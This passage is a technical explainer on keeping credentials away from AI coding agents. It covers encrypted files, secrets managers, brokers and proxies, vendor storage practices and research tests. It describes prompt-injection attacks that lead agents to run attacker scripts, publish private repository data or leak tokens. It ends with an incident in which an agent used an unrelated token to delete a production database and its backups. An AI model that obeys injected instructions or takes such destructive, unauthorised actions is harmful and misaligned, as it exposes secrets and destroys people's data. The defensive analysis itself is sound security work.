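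A keychain does help against accidental publication. Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage* describes a command-line tool, gcx, whose settings file contains only a reference to a keychain entry. The reference is tied to the file's location and to the service it is for, so a copy of the file does not give access to the credential. If the shop's settings worked like this and someone pushed them to GitHub, strangers would get only a reference they couldn't use.

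### An encrypted file

A team that wants to keep its settings in Git can use SOPS, which encrypts the values with a random data key but leaves names such as `DB_PASSWORD` readable. A second program, age, encrypts the data key so that only named recipients can recover it with their private keys. Git stores the encrypted values and the encrypted data key, while each developer keeps a private key on their laptop, outside the repository. Someone who copies only the repository therefore can't decrypt the values.

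The encryption also protects against tampering. SOPS stores a tag, a short value computed from the contents with a secret key. If someone changes the file without that key, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Without the tag, a person with write access might swap one encrypted credential for another.

UT Austin recommends a small wrapper program that decrypts one file, passes its values to one command as environment variables, and leaves no plaintext on disk. With a separate file for each service, the shop's migration would get the database password and the code formatter would not. But when someone edits such a file by hand, SOPS writes a temporary plaintext copy while the editor is open, and the editor may keep its own backup.

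UT Austin calls its rule about which folders may request which file "a guardrail, not a boundary" against code that can read the private key. The slides describe a June 2026 experiment in which the research group 0DIN asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. Following instructions in an error message, the agent ran a set-up script that fetched a command from the attacker's domain records and gave the attacker a shell running as the developer. From that shell, the attacker could use the developer's private key to decrypt the shop's file as the wrapper does.

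Encryption at rest protects stored data only from people who get the storage without the key. If the agent's own process is allowed to decrypt a secret, an injected instruction that makes it do so bypasses the encryption, however strong the cipher is.

Some tools try to forbid the agent from reading the key. Netclaw's *Secrets Management* describes an encrypted secrets file and a directory of keys on the same disk, and the tool blocks its agent from reading or changing either. That should prevent the agent from opening them by accident, but the block doesn't apply to a package's install script running outside the tool. Ganesan lists coding-agent exploits from 2025 and 2026 in which repository settings bypassed trust prompts and attackers escaped write sandboxes, and attributes these exploits to controls that ran inside the agent.

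### Secrets managers and envelope encryption

A central secrets manager is a server that keeps secrets for many programs and releases them to callers it recognises. It commonly uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the secret and another, kept elsewhere, encrypts that key. For the shop's password it works as follows:

1. The manager generates a random data key and encrypts the password with it.
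2. It sends the data key to a separate key service, which encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the service.
3. The manager saves the encrypted password and the encrypted data key, and erases the plaintext of both.
4. When the migration asks for the password, the manager sends the encrypted data key to the key service and proves its own identity.
5. The key service checks whether this caller may decrypt, records the request, and either returns the data key or refuses.
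6. The manager decrypts the password, gives it to the migration and erases the data key again.

The manager's database contains only the secret encrypted with a data key and the data key encrypted with a master key. The master key is not in the database, so someone who steals a backup can't decrypt the secret from the backup alone.

An intruder who takes over the running manager is in a better position, because the key service still accepts the manager's requests. But the intruder has to make those requests, so the shop can spot an unusual number of them and tell the key service to refuse the rest. This protection is weaker if the manager keeps data keys in memory to save time, because one recorded request may then cover many reads. The record also lists the manager as the caller, so it doesn't show which agent requested the password.

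Good encryption modes can also bind a visible label, which UT Austin calls associated data, to the ciphertext. Suppose the label is "production password" and someone who can edit the database moves the ciphertext to the slot for the test password. Decryption would fail because the label would no longer match, so a test script could not use the password to connect to production.

The security of an encrypted secret depends largely on where the master key is kept. Redis gives its database-operations agent a separate data key for each secret and keeps the master key outside the database in an environment variable. A copy of the database alone doesn't expose the secrets, but a process that can read both the database and that variable can decrypt them all, and no outside service can refuse or record the decryption. Redis lists a key service among its options for future hardening. AWS's *Customer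 managed keys* describes a hosted security agent that encrypts a customer's data under a master key the customer controls.

If the agent itself asks the manager for the password, the password still ends up in the context window.

### The credential that opens the store

A secrets manager must authenticate the migration before it releases the database password, and the migration normally authenticates with a credential. The bootstrap problem is that this credential must also be stored. If the developer puts it in `.env`, the shop has replaced the database password with a credential that can retrieve it, and possibly other secrets as well.

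Agent tools also need a credential to reach a vault or gateway that holds secrets. Claude Code can run a script to get its login, and Anthropic's *Authentication* suggests this for short-lived tokens fetched from a vault, but the script needs some way to log in to the vault. NVIDIA's *Gateway Authentication* describes a command-line program that logs in through the browser, saves the resulting token on the developer's machine and attaches it to later connections. That token can be used to reach the gateway, even if the secrets behind it are well protected.

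Silverfort tested a similar arrangement with Anthropic's apps gateway, a server that a company runs between its developers and the model. The gateway keeps the model provider's key off the laptop, and its sessions last about an hour. Silverfort read the gateway login from a developer's keychain, copied it to another computer and opened a session as that developer. The stolen refresh credential could open new sessions until the company disabled the account, so the one-hour limit did not end the thief's access. The second computer still had to reach the gateway's private address, and the company could cut off access centrally, but only after someone noticed the theft.

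In the cloud, a machine's role can replace a stored secret. This removes the file but leaves an ambient credential unless the operator blocks the agent's sandbox from reaching the metadata endpoint. Kenney and colleagues found in their vault test that requests from the sandbox to the AWS and Google Cloud metadata endpoints timed out, but they note that a timeout doesn't prove isolation. In Ganesan's design, the key service also measures the software running in the environment and releases keys only if the measurement matches an expected value.

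A laptop has no cloud provider to confirm its identity, so the chain of credentials usually ends with a person logging in or a key stored in the laptop's hardware. The organization still benefits if this last credential is easier to revoke, or harder to copy, than the password it protects.

### Keys that stay in hardware

Many laptops have a secure chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module or Apple's Secure Enclave, that can create a private key and sign with it but has no command for exporting it. Ganesan grades protection from AL0 to AL3. At AL0 the key is kept in ordinary software, and at AL1 it is kept in a system keystore without hardware isolation. AL2 puts the key in dedicated hardware, which a developer's laptop typically supports. AL3 also isolates the agent's code in a protected environment, which requires special cloud machines.

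The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish itself inside packages that its victims maintained, so every victim could infect others. Ganesan blames long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. If npm had required a signature made with a key that cannot be copied from a chip in the maintainer's laptop, the worm could not have used a stolen file to publish from another machine.

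But malicious code on the laptop could still use the chip to sign while the laptop is running. Ganesan proposes a separate process that controls access to the chip and allows signing only for programs it started. He concedes that this check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably show which process started another, so his design also requires a person to approve risky actions such as publishing a package. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so the design is supported only by argument so far.

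Hardware also suits only some credentials. A chip can protect a signing key, but a program that logs in with a password needs the password itself. The shop could switch PostgreSQL to client certificates and push to GitHub with an SSH key, and in principle keep both private keys in hardware. It couldn't do this with an outside service that accepts only API keys.

### What the toolmakers document

Makers of agent tools mostly document how a tool stores its own login to the model, not what happens to a customer's database password. That login can share a file with other secrets. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that, in a check of version 2.1.257 on Linux, the file with Claude Code's login also contained access tokens for MCP servers. If the shop's developer connects to GitHub through MCP with OAuth, that token may end up there too. Anthropic's description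 of where the file is kept doesn't mention these tokens.

| Tool | Date of documentation | Documented storage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 November 2026 | Keychain on macOS, or a file with mode 0600 if the keychain rejects the login; the same kind of file on Linux; a file in the user's profile on Windows |
| Codex | 3 June 2026 | Plaintext file or the system's credential store |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 3 June 2026 | The system's keychain, or a plaintext file if none is available |
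| Cursor cloud agents | 3 September 2026 | Cursor's servers, with encryption at rest |
| NemoClaw | 1 December 2026 | The store of a separate gateway |

Coding agents often fall back to storing the login in a plain file when a more secure store is impractical. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes a setting that lets Codex users choose between a file and the credential store, but doesn't state which is the default. It says that users on a server without a browser can log in on another machine and copy the file across, and warns them to treat the file like a password. For automated build machines, it instructs users who keep the login in the credential store to switch to the file first. Each copy of the file is another place from which someone can steal the login.

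When no keychain is available, Copilot CLI asks the developer before storing the token in plaintext, and the default answer is no, according to GitHub's *Authentication errors* as of 28 July 2026. Claude Code's saved approvals gave developers no such warning.

A keychain also doesn't help if the tool takes its credential from somewhere else. GitHub warns that an environment variable silently overrides the keychain token, so Copilot CLI may use a token the developer set for another program. GitHub also notes that logging out deletes the local token without revoking it. The documentation doesn't cover which other programs can read Copilot CLI's keychain entry, the detail that mattered in Silverfort's finding about Claude Code.

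The documentation for NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, has changed the most. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* for an early release describes a plaintext file with mode 0600, and its example contains a GitHub token and an OpenAI key. By 20 May 2026, NVIDIA was telling users that a separate program, the OpenShell gateway, held the credentials and that NemoClaw no longer wrote them to the host's disk. Yet NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys*, last updated on 12 June, still gave the old location, so an administrator who relied on it would have looked for the secrets in the wrong place.

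According to NVIDIA's December documentation, an upgrade deletes a credential from the old plaintext file only after verifying that it has moved to the gateway, so unfamiliar or recently changed entries can remain in the file. The gateway's command-line program can list the names of stored credentials but not read back their values. Moving credentials to the gateway takes them out of the agent's sandbox. However, NVIDIA doesn't say whether or how the gateway encrypts its store, so someone who copies the gateway's disk might get the credentials in plaintext.

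### Agents on someone else's servers

With a hosted agent, the shop also has to ask about the vendor's other customers, its staff and its backups.

Cursor gives the most detail about how it separates customers. According to its *Security overview*, dated 5 September 2026, each cloud agent gets its own virtual machine, in an AWS account apart from the rest of Cursor's production systems. Cursor encrypts each agent's session data under a separate key, and enterprise customers can supply their own master key. This separation should keep an attacker who controls one agent from reading another customer's session. Cursor describes the separate keys as protecting session data, which may not include the secrets a customer has saved for later use.

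Cursor's *Secrets & Network* states that only the Cloud Agent user can see the saved secrets. But Cursor's systems must be able to decrypt the shop's password to put it in the virtual machine, so an intruder who controlled those systems might be able to decrypt it too. Laravel, whose cloud service hosts web applications, gives an intruder slightly less opportunity. The customer's browser encrypts a secret before sending it, and Laravel decrypts it only when creating a deployment that uses it. The secret still has to exist in plaintext on Laravel's systems at that point.

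In a breach like the one Hugging Face disclosed in 2024, encryption at rest would help if the intruder copied only the database. But a host that runs its customers' programs with their secrets can also decrypt those secrets, so an intruder who gains control of the decryption process can get the plaintext.

Backups make deletion harder to verify. If the shop deletes its password from a vendor's settings page, older backups may still contain the ciphertext. With envelope encryption, destroying every copy of the key makes all the ciphertext unreadable at once. A customer that controls its own master key can do this without the vendor's help, but destroying the key won't affect plaintext in a log or a saved disk image.

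A cloud agent's disk image can keep a copy of a secret, as a backup can. Infisical, which sells a secrets manager, explains that Cursor restores each agent's machine from a snapshot and caches the result of the installation step, but runs a separate start-up step on every boot. Infisical recommends fetching secrets in the start-up step. If the shop's installation step wrote the database password to a file, later agents might get the file too, after the developer had forgotten about it.

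A customer can check very little of this from inside the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues, who tested their own employer's vault, say they did not verify its encryption, separation between customers, administrative access or deletion. An ordinary customer has even less to go on and depends on the vendor's statements or an independent audit.

A host can also give secrets to a set-up script and remove them before the model starts work. This works for a token that downloads private packages, which the agent won't need again, but not for the shop's database password if the agent has to run the migration itself.

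Cursor leaves runtime secrets in environment variables but redacts their contents. In April 2026 Cursor's *Security & Network* stated that the model does not see redacted secrets, that chat transcripts do not contain them, and that Cursor rejects commits that include them. This addresses much of the accidental copying described earlier. However, a program that the agent starts can still read the variable, and if it printed the password backwards, a filter that looks for the exact password would presumably miss it.

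Redaction can also damage files. A reply to a user's report in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code* explains that the model sees a placeholder instead of the real value and may write the placeholder back into the file. The suggested workaround was to mark only real secrets for redaction, not ordinary settings such as the name of a cloud region.

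NemoClaw instead gives the agent placeholders from the start, and a proxy replaces them with the real credentials as requests leave the sandbox. During set-up, NemoClaw also searches the live sandbox for the raw key to the chosen web search service. It does not report the sandbox as ready if the key is visible or the check fails. NVIDIA describes this check only for the web search key, but it would also be useful for a database password.

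## Letting the agent use a secret it never sees

NemoClaw's proxy is one kind of broker. The agent tells the broker what it wants done and gets back the result, while the broker keeps the credential.

### The path of one request

Suppose the shop's agent has written the migration script and pushed it to a branch on GitHub. It can then open the pull request through a broker as follows:

1. The agent names a connection, such as `shop-github`, and an action, "open a pull request". It supplies the branch, title and description, but no token.
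2. The broker works out which process is calling and whether that process may use the connection.
3. It checks where the request would go. The host must be `api.github.com`, the method must be POST, which creates something, and the path must be the one for pull requests in the shop's own repository.
4. It checks the rest of the request. The agent may not supply its own authorization header, and the body may contain only the fields that a pull request needs.
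5. It takes the GitHub token from its store and adds it to the request.
6. It sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
7. It removes any copy of the token from GitHub's response and returns the rest, which includes the number of the new pull request.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that works in much this way. The broker checks each request's method, host and path, then the headers and the size of the body, and finally whether the body matches a schema, a formal description of what it may contain. If any check fails, the broker refuses the request without using the credential. The agent also has to get the broker's approval for a type of action before taking it. If the broker approves, it gives the agent a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. Each call needs a new sequence number and a one-time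 random value, so someone who records a call can't repeat it.

The broker must identify the caller without relying on a name the caller supplies. CapSeal's broker runs on the same machine as the agent and checks with the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection. In a cluster of servers, a program called SPIRE can do a similar job. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that SPIRE checks properties of a process, such as its user account and the fingerprint of its container image, before issuing it an identity, so a rogue process on the same host can't get another program's identity simply by requesting it.

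The broker's other checks depend on identifying the caller correctly. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) attacked their own broker and found that a stolen token worked if the thief could also present the victim's identity. On a laptop, a package's install script runs under the same account as the agent, so a broker that checks only the account can't tell them apart. Identifying the caller also doesn't help if injected text has misdirected the agent, because the request still comes from the right process.

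### Pushing the branch

Before opening the pull request, the agent has to push its branch, and a push requires an exchange between two Git programs instead of a single web request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that handles the push for Claude Code on the web. The Git program in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a stand-in credential. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the push, for example checking that it goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the push to GitHub.

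InfoQ (2025) reported this design in November 2025, and Anthropic's documentation still described it a year later. According to Anthropic, the real GitHub credential stays encrypted on its servers, and the virtual machine gets a short-lived credential that works only for that session. If the shop's agent followed a planted comment and tried to overwrite the main branch, the proxy would block the push even if the GitHub token allowed it. This applies to environments Anthropic hosts, so a company that runs sessions on its own machines has to protect its Git credentials itself.

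Kilo, which makes another coding agent, also gives its sandbox a short-lived token in place of the real one. Code in the sandbox can read such a stand-in and perhaps steal it, but a thief could do much less with it than with a GitHub token because it expires soon and GitHub doesn't accept it.

### The database login

A proxy that replaces placeholders with real passwords doesn't work when the migration program logs in to PostgreSQL with SCRAM, the modern password method. The program and the server exchange messages in PostgreSQL's own format, not HTTP. With SCRAM, those messages never include the password. The server sends a random challenge, and the program computes an answer from the challenge and the password. If the program has only the placeholder, its answer is wrong and doesn't contain the placeholder for the proxy to replace.

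Requests to Amazon Web Services raise a similar difficulty because they carry a signature computed with the secret key. Anthropic documents a proxy for Claude Code's local sandbox that recalculates the signature with the real key. The proxy can't re-sign some requests, including streaming uploads and requests to web addresses signed in advance, so those fail.

A proxy for PostgreSQL would have to accept a stand-in password from the migration program, log in to the server with the real one, and then pass messages between the program and the server. Claude Code's sandbox proxy doesn't do this. Most database drivers ignore the settings that direct traffic to it, and a sandboxed program has no other route to the network, so the migration can't connect. Anthropic suggests running the migration script outside the sandbox, with a prompt for the developer to approve each run. The script would then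 have the developer's full access, and the riskiest step of the job would lose the sandbox's protection. Anthropic also warns that Claude can edit the script if it is in the project folder.

Cursor recommends a tunnel for reaching private databases. The agent connects to a port on its own machine, and the tunnel forwards the traffic to the database. The tunnel doesn't log the agent in, so the agent still needs the password.

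CapSeal's approach to SSH, the protocol for running commands on remote servers, is a better model. Its broker runs the remote command itself and gives the agent only the output. The permission specifies the server, the account and an approved form of command, and limits the number of arguments and the length of the output. The broker also compares the server's public key with one recorded in advance, so it rejects an impostor server with the right name.

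The shop could build the same thing for migrations. The agent would send the script's file name and the Git commit that contains it. The broker would fetch that version, connect to the production server, verify the server's certificate, log in as the migration account and run the script. It would then report success or return a shortened error message. This is the deployment service described earlier, with checks on what it will run.

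Those checks are harder to write for SQL than for web addresses. The broker could allow only statements that add a column to the orders table, but many migrations also fill in old rows or create functions that run further SQL. A simpler rule is to run only scripts that a colleague has approved. The broker would store a hash of the approved file and refuse to run the script if the file had changed. The agent would then have to open the pull request before running the migration, which many teams would prefer anyway.

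### Wrappers, proxies and typed actions

Tools that claim to keep secrets from agents use quite different designs. A wrapper starts a program and gives it the secret. A network proxy adds the secret to outgoing requests. A broker with typed actions, such as CapSeal, performs only predefined actions.

| Design | What handles the plaintext | What it can check | Use for the shop's migration |
|---|---|---|---|
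| Wrapper | A program that the agent chose to run | Little beyond the name of the secret | Works with the ordinary PostgreSQL client |
| Network proxy | The proxy, outside the sandbox | The destination, and the full request if it can decrypt the traffic | Works only if the proxy can handle PostgreSQL's login |
| Broker with typed actions | The broker | Every field of the action | Works once someone has written a migration action |

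AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a wrapper called `asm-exec`. The agent writes a reference where the password would go, and the wrapper fetches the password and starts the program with it. The shop's migration might look like this, adapted from AWS's PostgreSQL example:

```
asm-exec -- psql "host=db.internal user=migrator
  password={{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/shop-db:SecretString:password}}"
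  -f add_column.sql
```

The model sees only the reference. If the developer clicks "don't ask again" on this command, the saved rule also contains the reference rather than the password, so it wouldn't cause the kind of exposure Apiiro found. AWS adds a hook, a check that runs before the agent's tool calls and blocks attempts to read a secret directly from the secrets manager.

AWS calls the arrangement "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". The agent chooses which program gets the password, so it could run `echo` instead of `psql` to print it, and AWS describes no filter that would remove it from the output. The password is also in the arguments of the `psql` process, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it. The bootstrap problem also returns, because the wrapper needs an AWS identity that can read the secret. If that identity is on the laptop, a package's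 install script can use it too, and the hook won't stop the script because the agent didn't make the call.

Turso, a database company, describes a wrapper that passes the secret to a program in an environment variable and replaces any copy in the program's output with asterisks. This would catch the debugging line that prints the shop's settings. But Turso's sample code cleans only standard output, and programs usually write error messages to a separate stream, which the shop would also have to clean. Turso says this cleaning "is not a sandbox", because a program that can read a secret can write it to a file or send it over the network. A wrapper therefore protects reasonably well against accidents but poorly against an agent following an attacker's instructions.

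A proxy keeps the secret away from every program in the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox can mask an environment variable with a placeholder, much as NemoClaw does, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts on the developer's list. In Docker's sandboxes, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on the developer's machine overwrites the authorization header of requests to known services. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which the proxy runs in a separate container beside each agent and limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

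The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add the secret. HTTPS encrypts the path, headers and body, so an ordinary proxy can read little more than the server's name. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package looks much the same as sending stolen data to an attacker at the level of network connections. Its sandbox therefore forces all outside traffic through a proxy that examines each request's method, address and body.

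The proxy reads the request by impersonating the destination server. It presents a certificate it made itself, which programs in the sandbox accept because they are configured to trust the proxy's signing key. It then opens its own encrypted connection to the real server. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), which uses the same technique for another purpose, warns that anyone who steals the signing key can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, reduces this risk by making a new key for each machine and restricting it to the hosts that need a secret.

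The protection also depends on the developer's settings. According to Anthropic, if the developer masks a secret without listing any hosts for it, the proxy puts the real value into requests to every allowed host. If the developer doesn't turn on decryption, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the login fails, but the secret isn't exposed. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files, so a malicious repository can't use them to redirect a token.

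The masking covers only shell commands, however. Claude Code's file-reading tool works outside the sandbox, so the agent could still open the shop's `.env` file and put the real password in the context window. To prevent this, the developer has to add a separate permission rule or, better, remove the password from the file.

Typed actions give the tightest control, but someone has to define each one. For services such as Git and databases, Anthropic recommends a version in which the agent calls a custom tool and a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This avoids the decryption and the extra certificates. But if the shop has defined only "open a pull request" and the agent also needs to add a reviewer, it has to stop until someone adds that action. This may tempt developers to define one very general action, which would be little better than a proxy.

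### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly, using scripted HTTP and SSH scenarios run against servers on their own machine. Some scenarios gave the agent a legitimate task. The others used prompts meant to make it either reveal the credential or use it for something that wasn't permitted.

| Outcome | Baselines | CapSeal |
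|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Credential misused, HTTP or SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

HTTP leakage fell from every trial in the baselines to none with CapSeal. This isn't surprising, because the baseline agents had the key and the prompt told them to reveal it, while CapSeal's agent didn't have the key. The result mainly confirms that the prototype doesn't expose the key by some other route.

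CapSeal checks hosts, paths and commands to prevent misuse, but the misuse test shows no advantage for it because no misuse succeeded with either CapSeal or the baselines. The 95% confidence interval for each zero rate extends to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials, so even the baselines may occasionally allow misuse of a credential. A useful repeat would need attacks that succeed against the baselines.

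CapSeal added little delay. Over 500 trials, the median HTTP request took 0.160 ms without CapSeal and 0.309 ms with it. For SSH commands, the difference was 0.208 ms. The HTTP time nearly doubled only because the server was on the same machine. A request to GitHub takes many milliseconds and a model's response often takes seconds, so nobody would notice the added time.

Dantuluri and Sundi provide some of the missing evidence on misuse. They built a broker in about 160 lines of Python and compared it with a setup in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what it may do. They assumed the attacker fully controlled the model. All four attacks succeeded against the shared token and failed against the broker, which also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked helper agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared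 with 8,100 without it.

That last comparison depends heavily on the set-up. The helper could take 1.5 actions because its permission covered about that many, and a real coding task may need far more. The authors also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same ideas, and they have not released the code. Their result does show that once someone has written a narrow permission, a broker can enforce it even if an attacker fully controls the model.

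Kenney and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier example of code using GitHub without a token, tested a commercial product, Corvic Security Vault, instead of a prototype. On 27 September 2026 they ran 16 checks from inside its sandbox, and all 16 had the expected result. They found no credentials in 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly keep them. They also sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive, and no token appeared in the replies. A request to OpenAI while the GitHub connection was active failed for lack of authentication, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to it.

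One connection, to the economic data service FRED, failed, though Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the 16 security checks. FRED requires its key in the web address, but someone had configured the vault to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. The researchers count this as a safe failure because no credential leaked and nobody got unauthorised access. However, it weakens the FRED experiment, which doesn't show the vault successfully using the key. A vault that never attached the key would also have passed the leak checks. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, because the login worked.

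The authors ran 16 checks on their own company's product, which they describe as too few to estimate how often anything goes wrong. The study is decent evidence that the product can keep a GitHub token away from ordinary code in its sandbox, but not much evidence about how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

### Requests that are permitted and harmful

A broker can check that a request fits the rules, but not whether the developer would want it, which is the confused deputy problem again. The shop's broker will open a pull request whose description contains private source code, because the request body has the right fields. If the repository is public, the attacker can read the code there.

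Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with more permission than it needs. The scores are their own judgements, but the order of the reductions is sensible, since a vault hides a token without changing what the token can do.

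Narrower rules can prevent some misuse. A list of allowed hosts is often too broad. Docker's proxy, for example, adds the developer's GitHub token to requests for six domains, including `gist.github.com`, where people publish snippets of text. If the token's scope covers gists, a hijacked agent could publish the shop's code there without seeing the token. Checking the method and path would stop that, and Anthropic's check on the branch is narrower still. But no schema can determine whether the English text in a pull request reveals something private.

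For those cases the shop can require a person to approve the request. CapSeal's broker can require extra approval before it grants a permission, and Kenney and colleagues recommend approval for deletions, outside publication and changes to production systems. This works best if requests are rare and easy to judge. The shop's developer could review one migration a day carefully, but would probably stop reading closely if every commit needed approval.

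### Secrets that come back

A service may repeat a credential in its response. Some services have debugging pages that return the headers they received, and some include the rejected key in an error message. If the broker passes the response on unchanged, the agent sees the secret.

Brokers deal with this by searching responses for the secret and removing it, but like Cursor's redaction, the search can miss an altered copy. *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, a developer's account of building a small broker, includes a test in which the agent printed the file that held the secrets. The filter replaced the key before it reached the model, but the test also shows that commands in the sandbox could read the file. If the agent had encoded its contents before printing them, the filter would not have recognised the key. The developer treats the plain file as a stand-in for a secrets manager, which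 would remove this route.

Filters can look for more forms of the secret. *Tracekit Box* searches the requests that its proxy can read for the real value in several common encodings, including base64 and hexadecimal. An agent could still evade this search by splitting the key in half. A filter also can't recognise a secret that the broker doesn't know. If the shop's token allows the agent to create new access keys, the service returns each new key in its response, which gives the agent a working credential. The broker has to block all requests to create keys.

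A broker can also leak the secret if it replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request, as the broker in *Improving a Coding Agent Harness* and Docker's experimental custom secrets do. Suppose the shop used such a broker for GitHub and the agent followed a planted instruction to put the placeholder in the pull request's description. The broker would replace it with the real token, and GitHub would publish the token. *Tracekit Box* avoids this by replacing the placeholder only in one specified header and blocking the request if the placeholder appears anywhere else. That works for GitHub but not for services that require the key in the address, like FRED, or in the body. For these, the broker needs a rule that names the exact field.

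### Redirects and changed addresses

A web server can redirect a request to another address. If the broker follows the redirect and resends the credential, the credential goes to a server the broker never checked. Many HTTP libraries drop the standard authorization header when the host changes but may keep custom headers, which some services use for API keys.

The broker can refuse to follow redirects and return the new address to the agent, which must then make a new request that goes through all the checks. The broker in *Improving a Coding Agent Harness* stores a domain with each secret and connects only to that domain, even if the agent names another. A proxy that uses placeholders is safer by design. The program in the sandbox follows the redirect itself, but it has only the placeholder, and the proxy doesn't insert the real value for a host that isn't on the list.

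An attacker who controls a domain can also change the address it points to after the broker has approved it, a trick called DNS rebinding. *Tracekit Box* looks up the address once and connects to the address it checked. Claude Code's proxy now refuses a host name that points only to the developer's own machine or to a cloud metadata endpoint, but Anthropic notes that versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the name pointed to.

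Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding, or an attacker taking over the approved service. In the last case, checking the address wouldn't protect the credential, because the broker would be sending it to the correct address.

### Programs that need the real key

Some programs can't work with a placeholder. An app that accepts only its maker's own certificate will reject the one a decrypting proxy presents. Anthropic warns that on macOS several common tools, including GitHub's command-line program, may fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. One of its suggested fixes is to run the tool outside the sandbox with its stored credentials. A developer who does this to open the shop's pull request loses the protection for the GitHub token. Docker lists another exception, in which a developer logs in through OAuth inside a sandbox that runs a third-party agent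 and the real token is stored there.

Docker's sandboxes can pass SSH signing requests to a program on the developer's machine, so the agent can use the key to push code but can't copy it. Jin and colleagues reject this arrangement because the agent could request signatures for purposes that nobody intended. Docker's network rules partly address this objection by limiting which servers the agent can reach. Running the whole command in the broker, as CapSeal does, is safer, but the CapSeal paper concedes that teams that rely on forwarded signing would have to change how they work.

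If a program needs the real key, the shop can move the program out of the agent's sandbox and let the broker run it, as with the migration. This works for a fixed command, but it is much less safe for a program that runs code the agent has written, such as a test suite, because that code could read the key and return it in the output. The shop would do better to give the tests a separate credential that works only on a test system.

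### One process that holds every key

A proxy keeps credentials in one secure place instead of giving copies to each agent. Anthropic counts this as an advantage, but it can also make the proxy a more attractive target. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* holds the keys for the model provider, GitHub, a project-tracking service and Google's cloud, so someone who breaks into it gets them all. Jin and colleagues call their broker a "high-value target", and their design doesn't protect it from an attacker with full control of the machine.

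They suggest running the broker in a protected area of the processor that even the operating system can't read, but their prototype doesn't include this. Ganesan proposes giving each service its own hardware-held key, with trusted software, not the agent, choosing the destination. That would stop an intruder from copying the keys, but it would work only with services that accept such keys.

A simpler measure is to run separate brokers for GitHub and the database, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the other's secrets. The shop would then have two brokers to maintain, and the database broker would still hold a password that can alter production tables.

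How much a broker helps depends on where it runs. Without one, the shop's secrets are already together in `.env`. A broker on a separate machine is a clear improvement, because it is a small program that doesn't install packages or read bug reports. A broker that runs under the developer's account and keeps its secrets in a file the account can read helps much less. It keeps the password out of the model's context window, but an install script like the one in the s1ngularity attack could open the file and take every secret in it.

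## Limiting what a credential can do and for how long

If an intruder breaks into the shop's broker and takes its GitHub token, the damage depends on what the token permits and how long it lasts. The same limits matter when the agent itself misuses the token, whether through prompt injection or by mistake.

### Cases in which scope set the damage

The GitHub attack described earlier, in which a malicious issue led an agent to publish private data, was a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The account used had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The researchers planted the issue in the public repository and asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent then opened a public pull request that revealed the user's private projects, salary and plan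 to move to South America.

Everything the agent did was within the token's permissions. The user's request needed access to only one public repository, and with a token limited to that repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. Invariant Labs considers ordinary token permissions too rigid and recommends a runtime rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This objection is reasonable, since an agent's needs change from task to task. But the rule only covers calls that pass through the software enforcing it, so anyone who copies the token can still use all its permissions.

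In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on agents in automated build systems. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan, helped by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, confirmed that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read pull requests or issues that outsiders can write. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes how both the attacker's instructions and the stolen secrets passed through GitHub.

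According to a second-hand summary, VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the Gemini agent exposed only its key for the model, while Claude Code and Copilot also exposed a GitHub token. A thief can use a model key to run up a bill, and can also change the code if the stolen GitHub token permits writing. An agent that reviews pull requests needs to read code and post comments, so its token doesn't need permission to push.

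The most damaging of these cases had no attacker. PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database quotes PocketOS founder Jer Crane as saying that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it hit a "credential mismatch". The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an unrelated Railway token and used it to delete the production database and its backups in one call, which took nine seconds.

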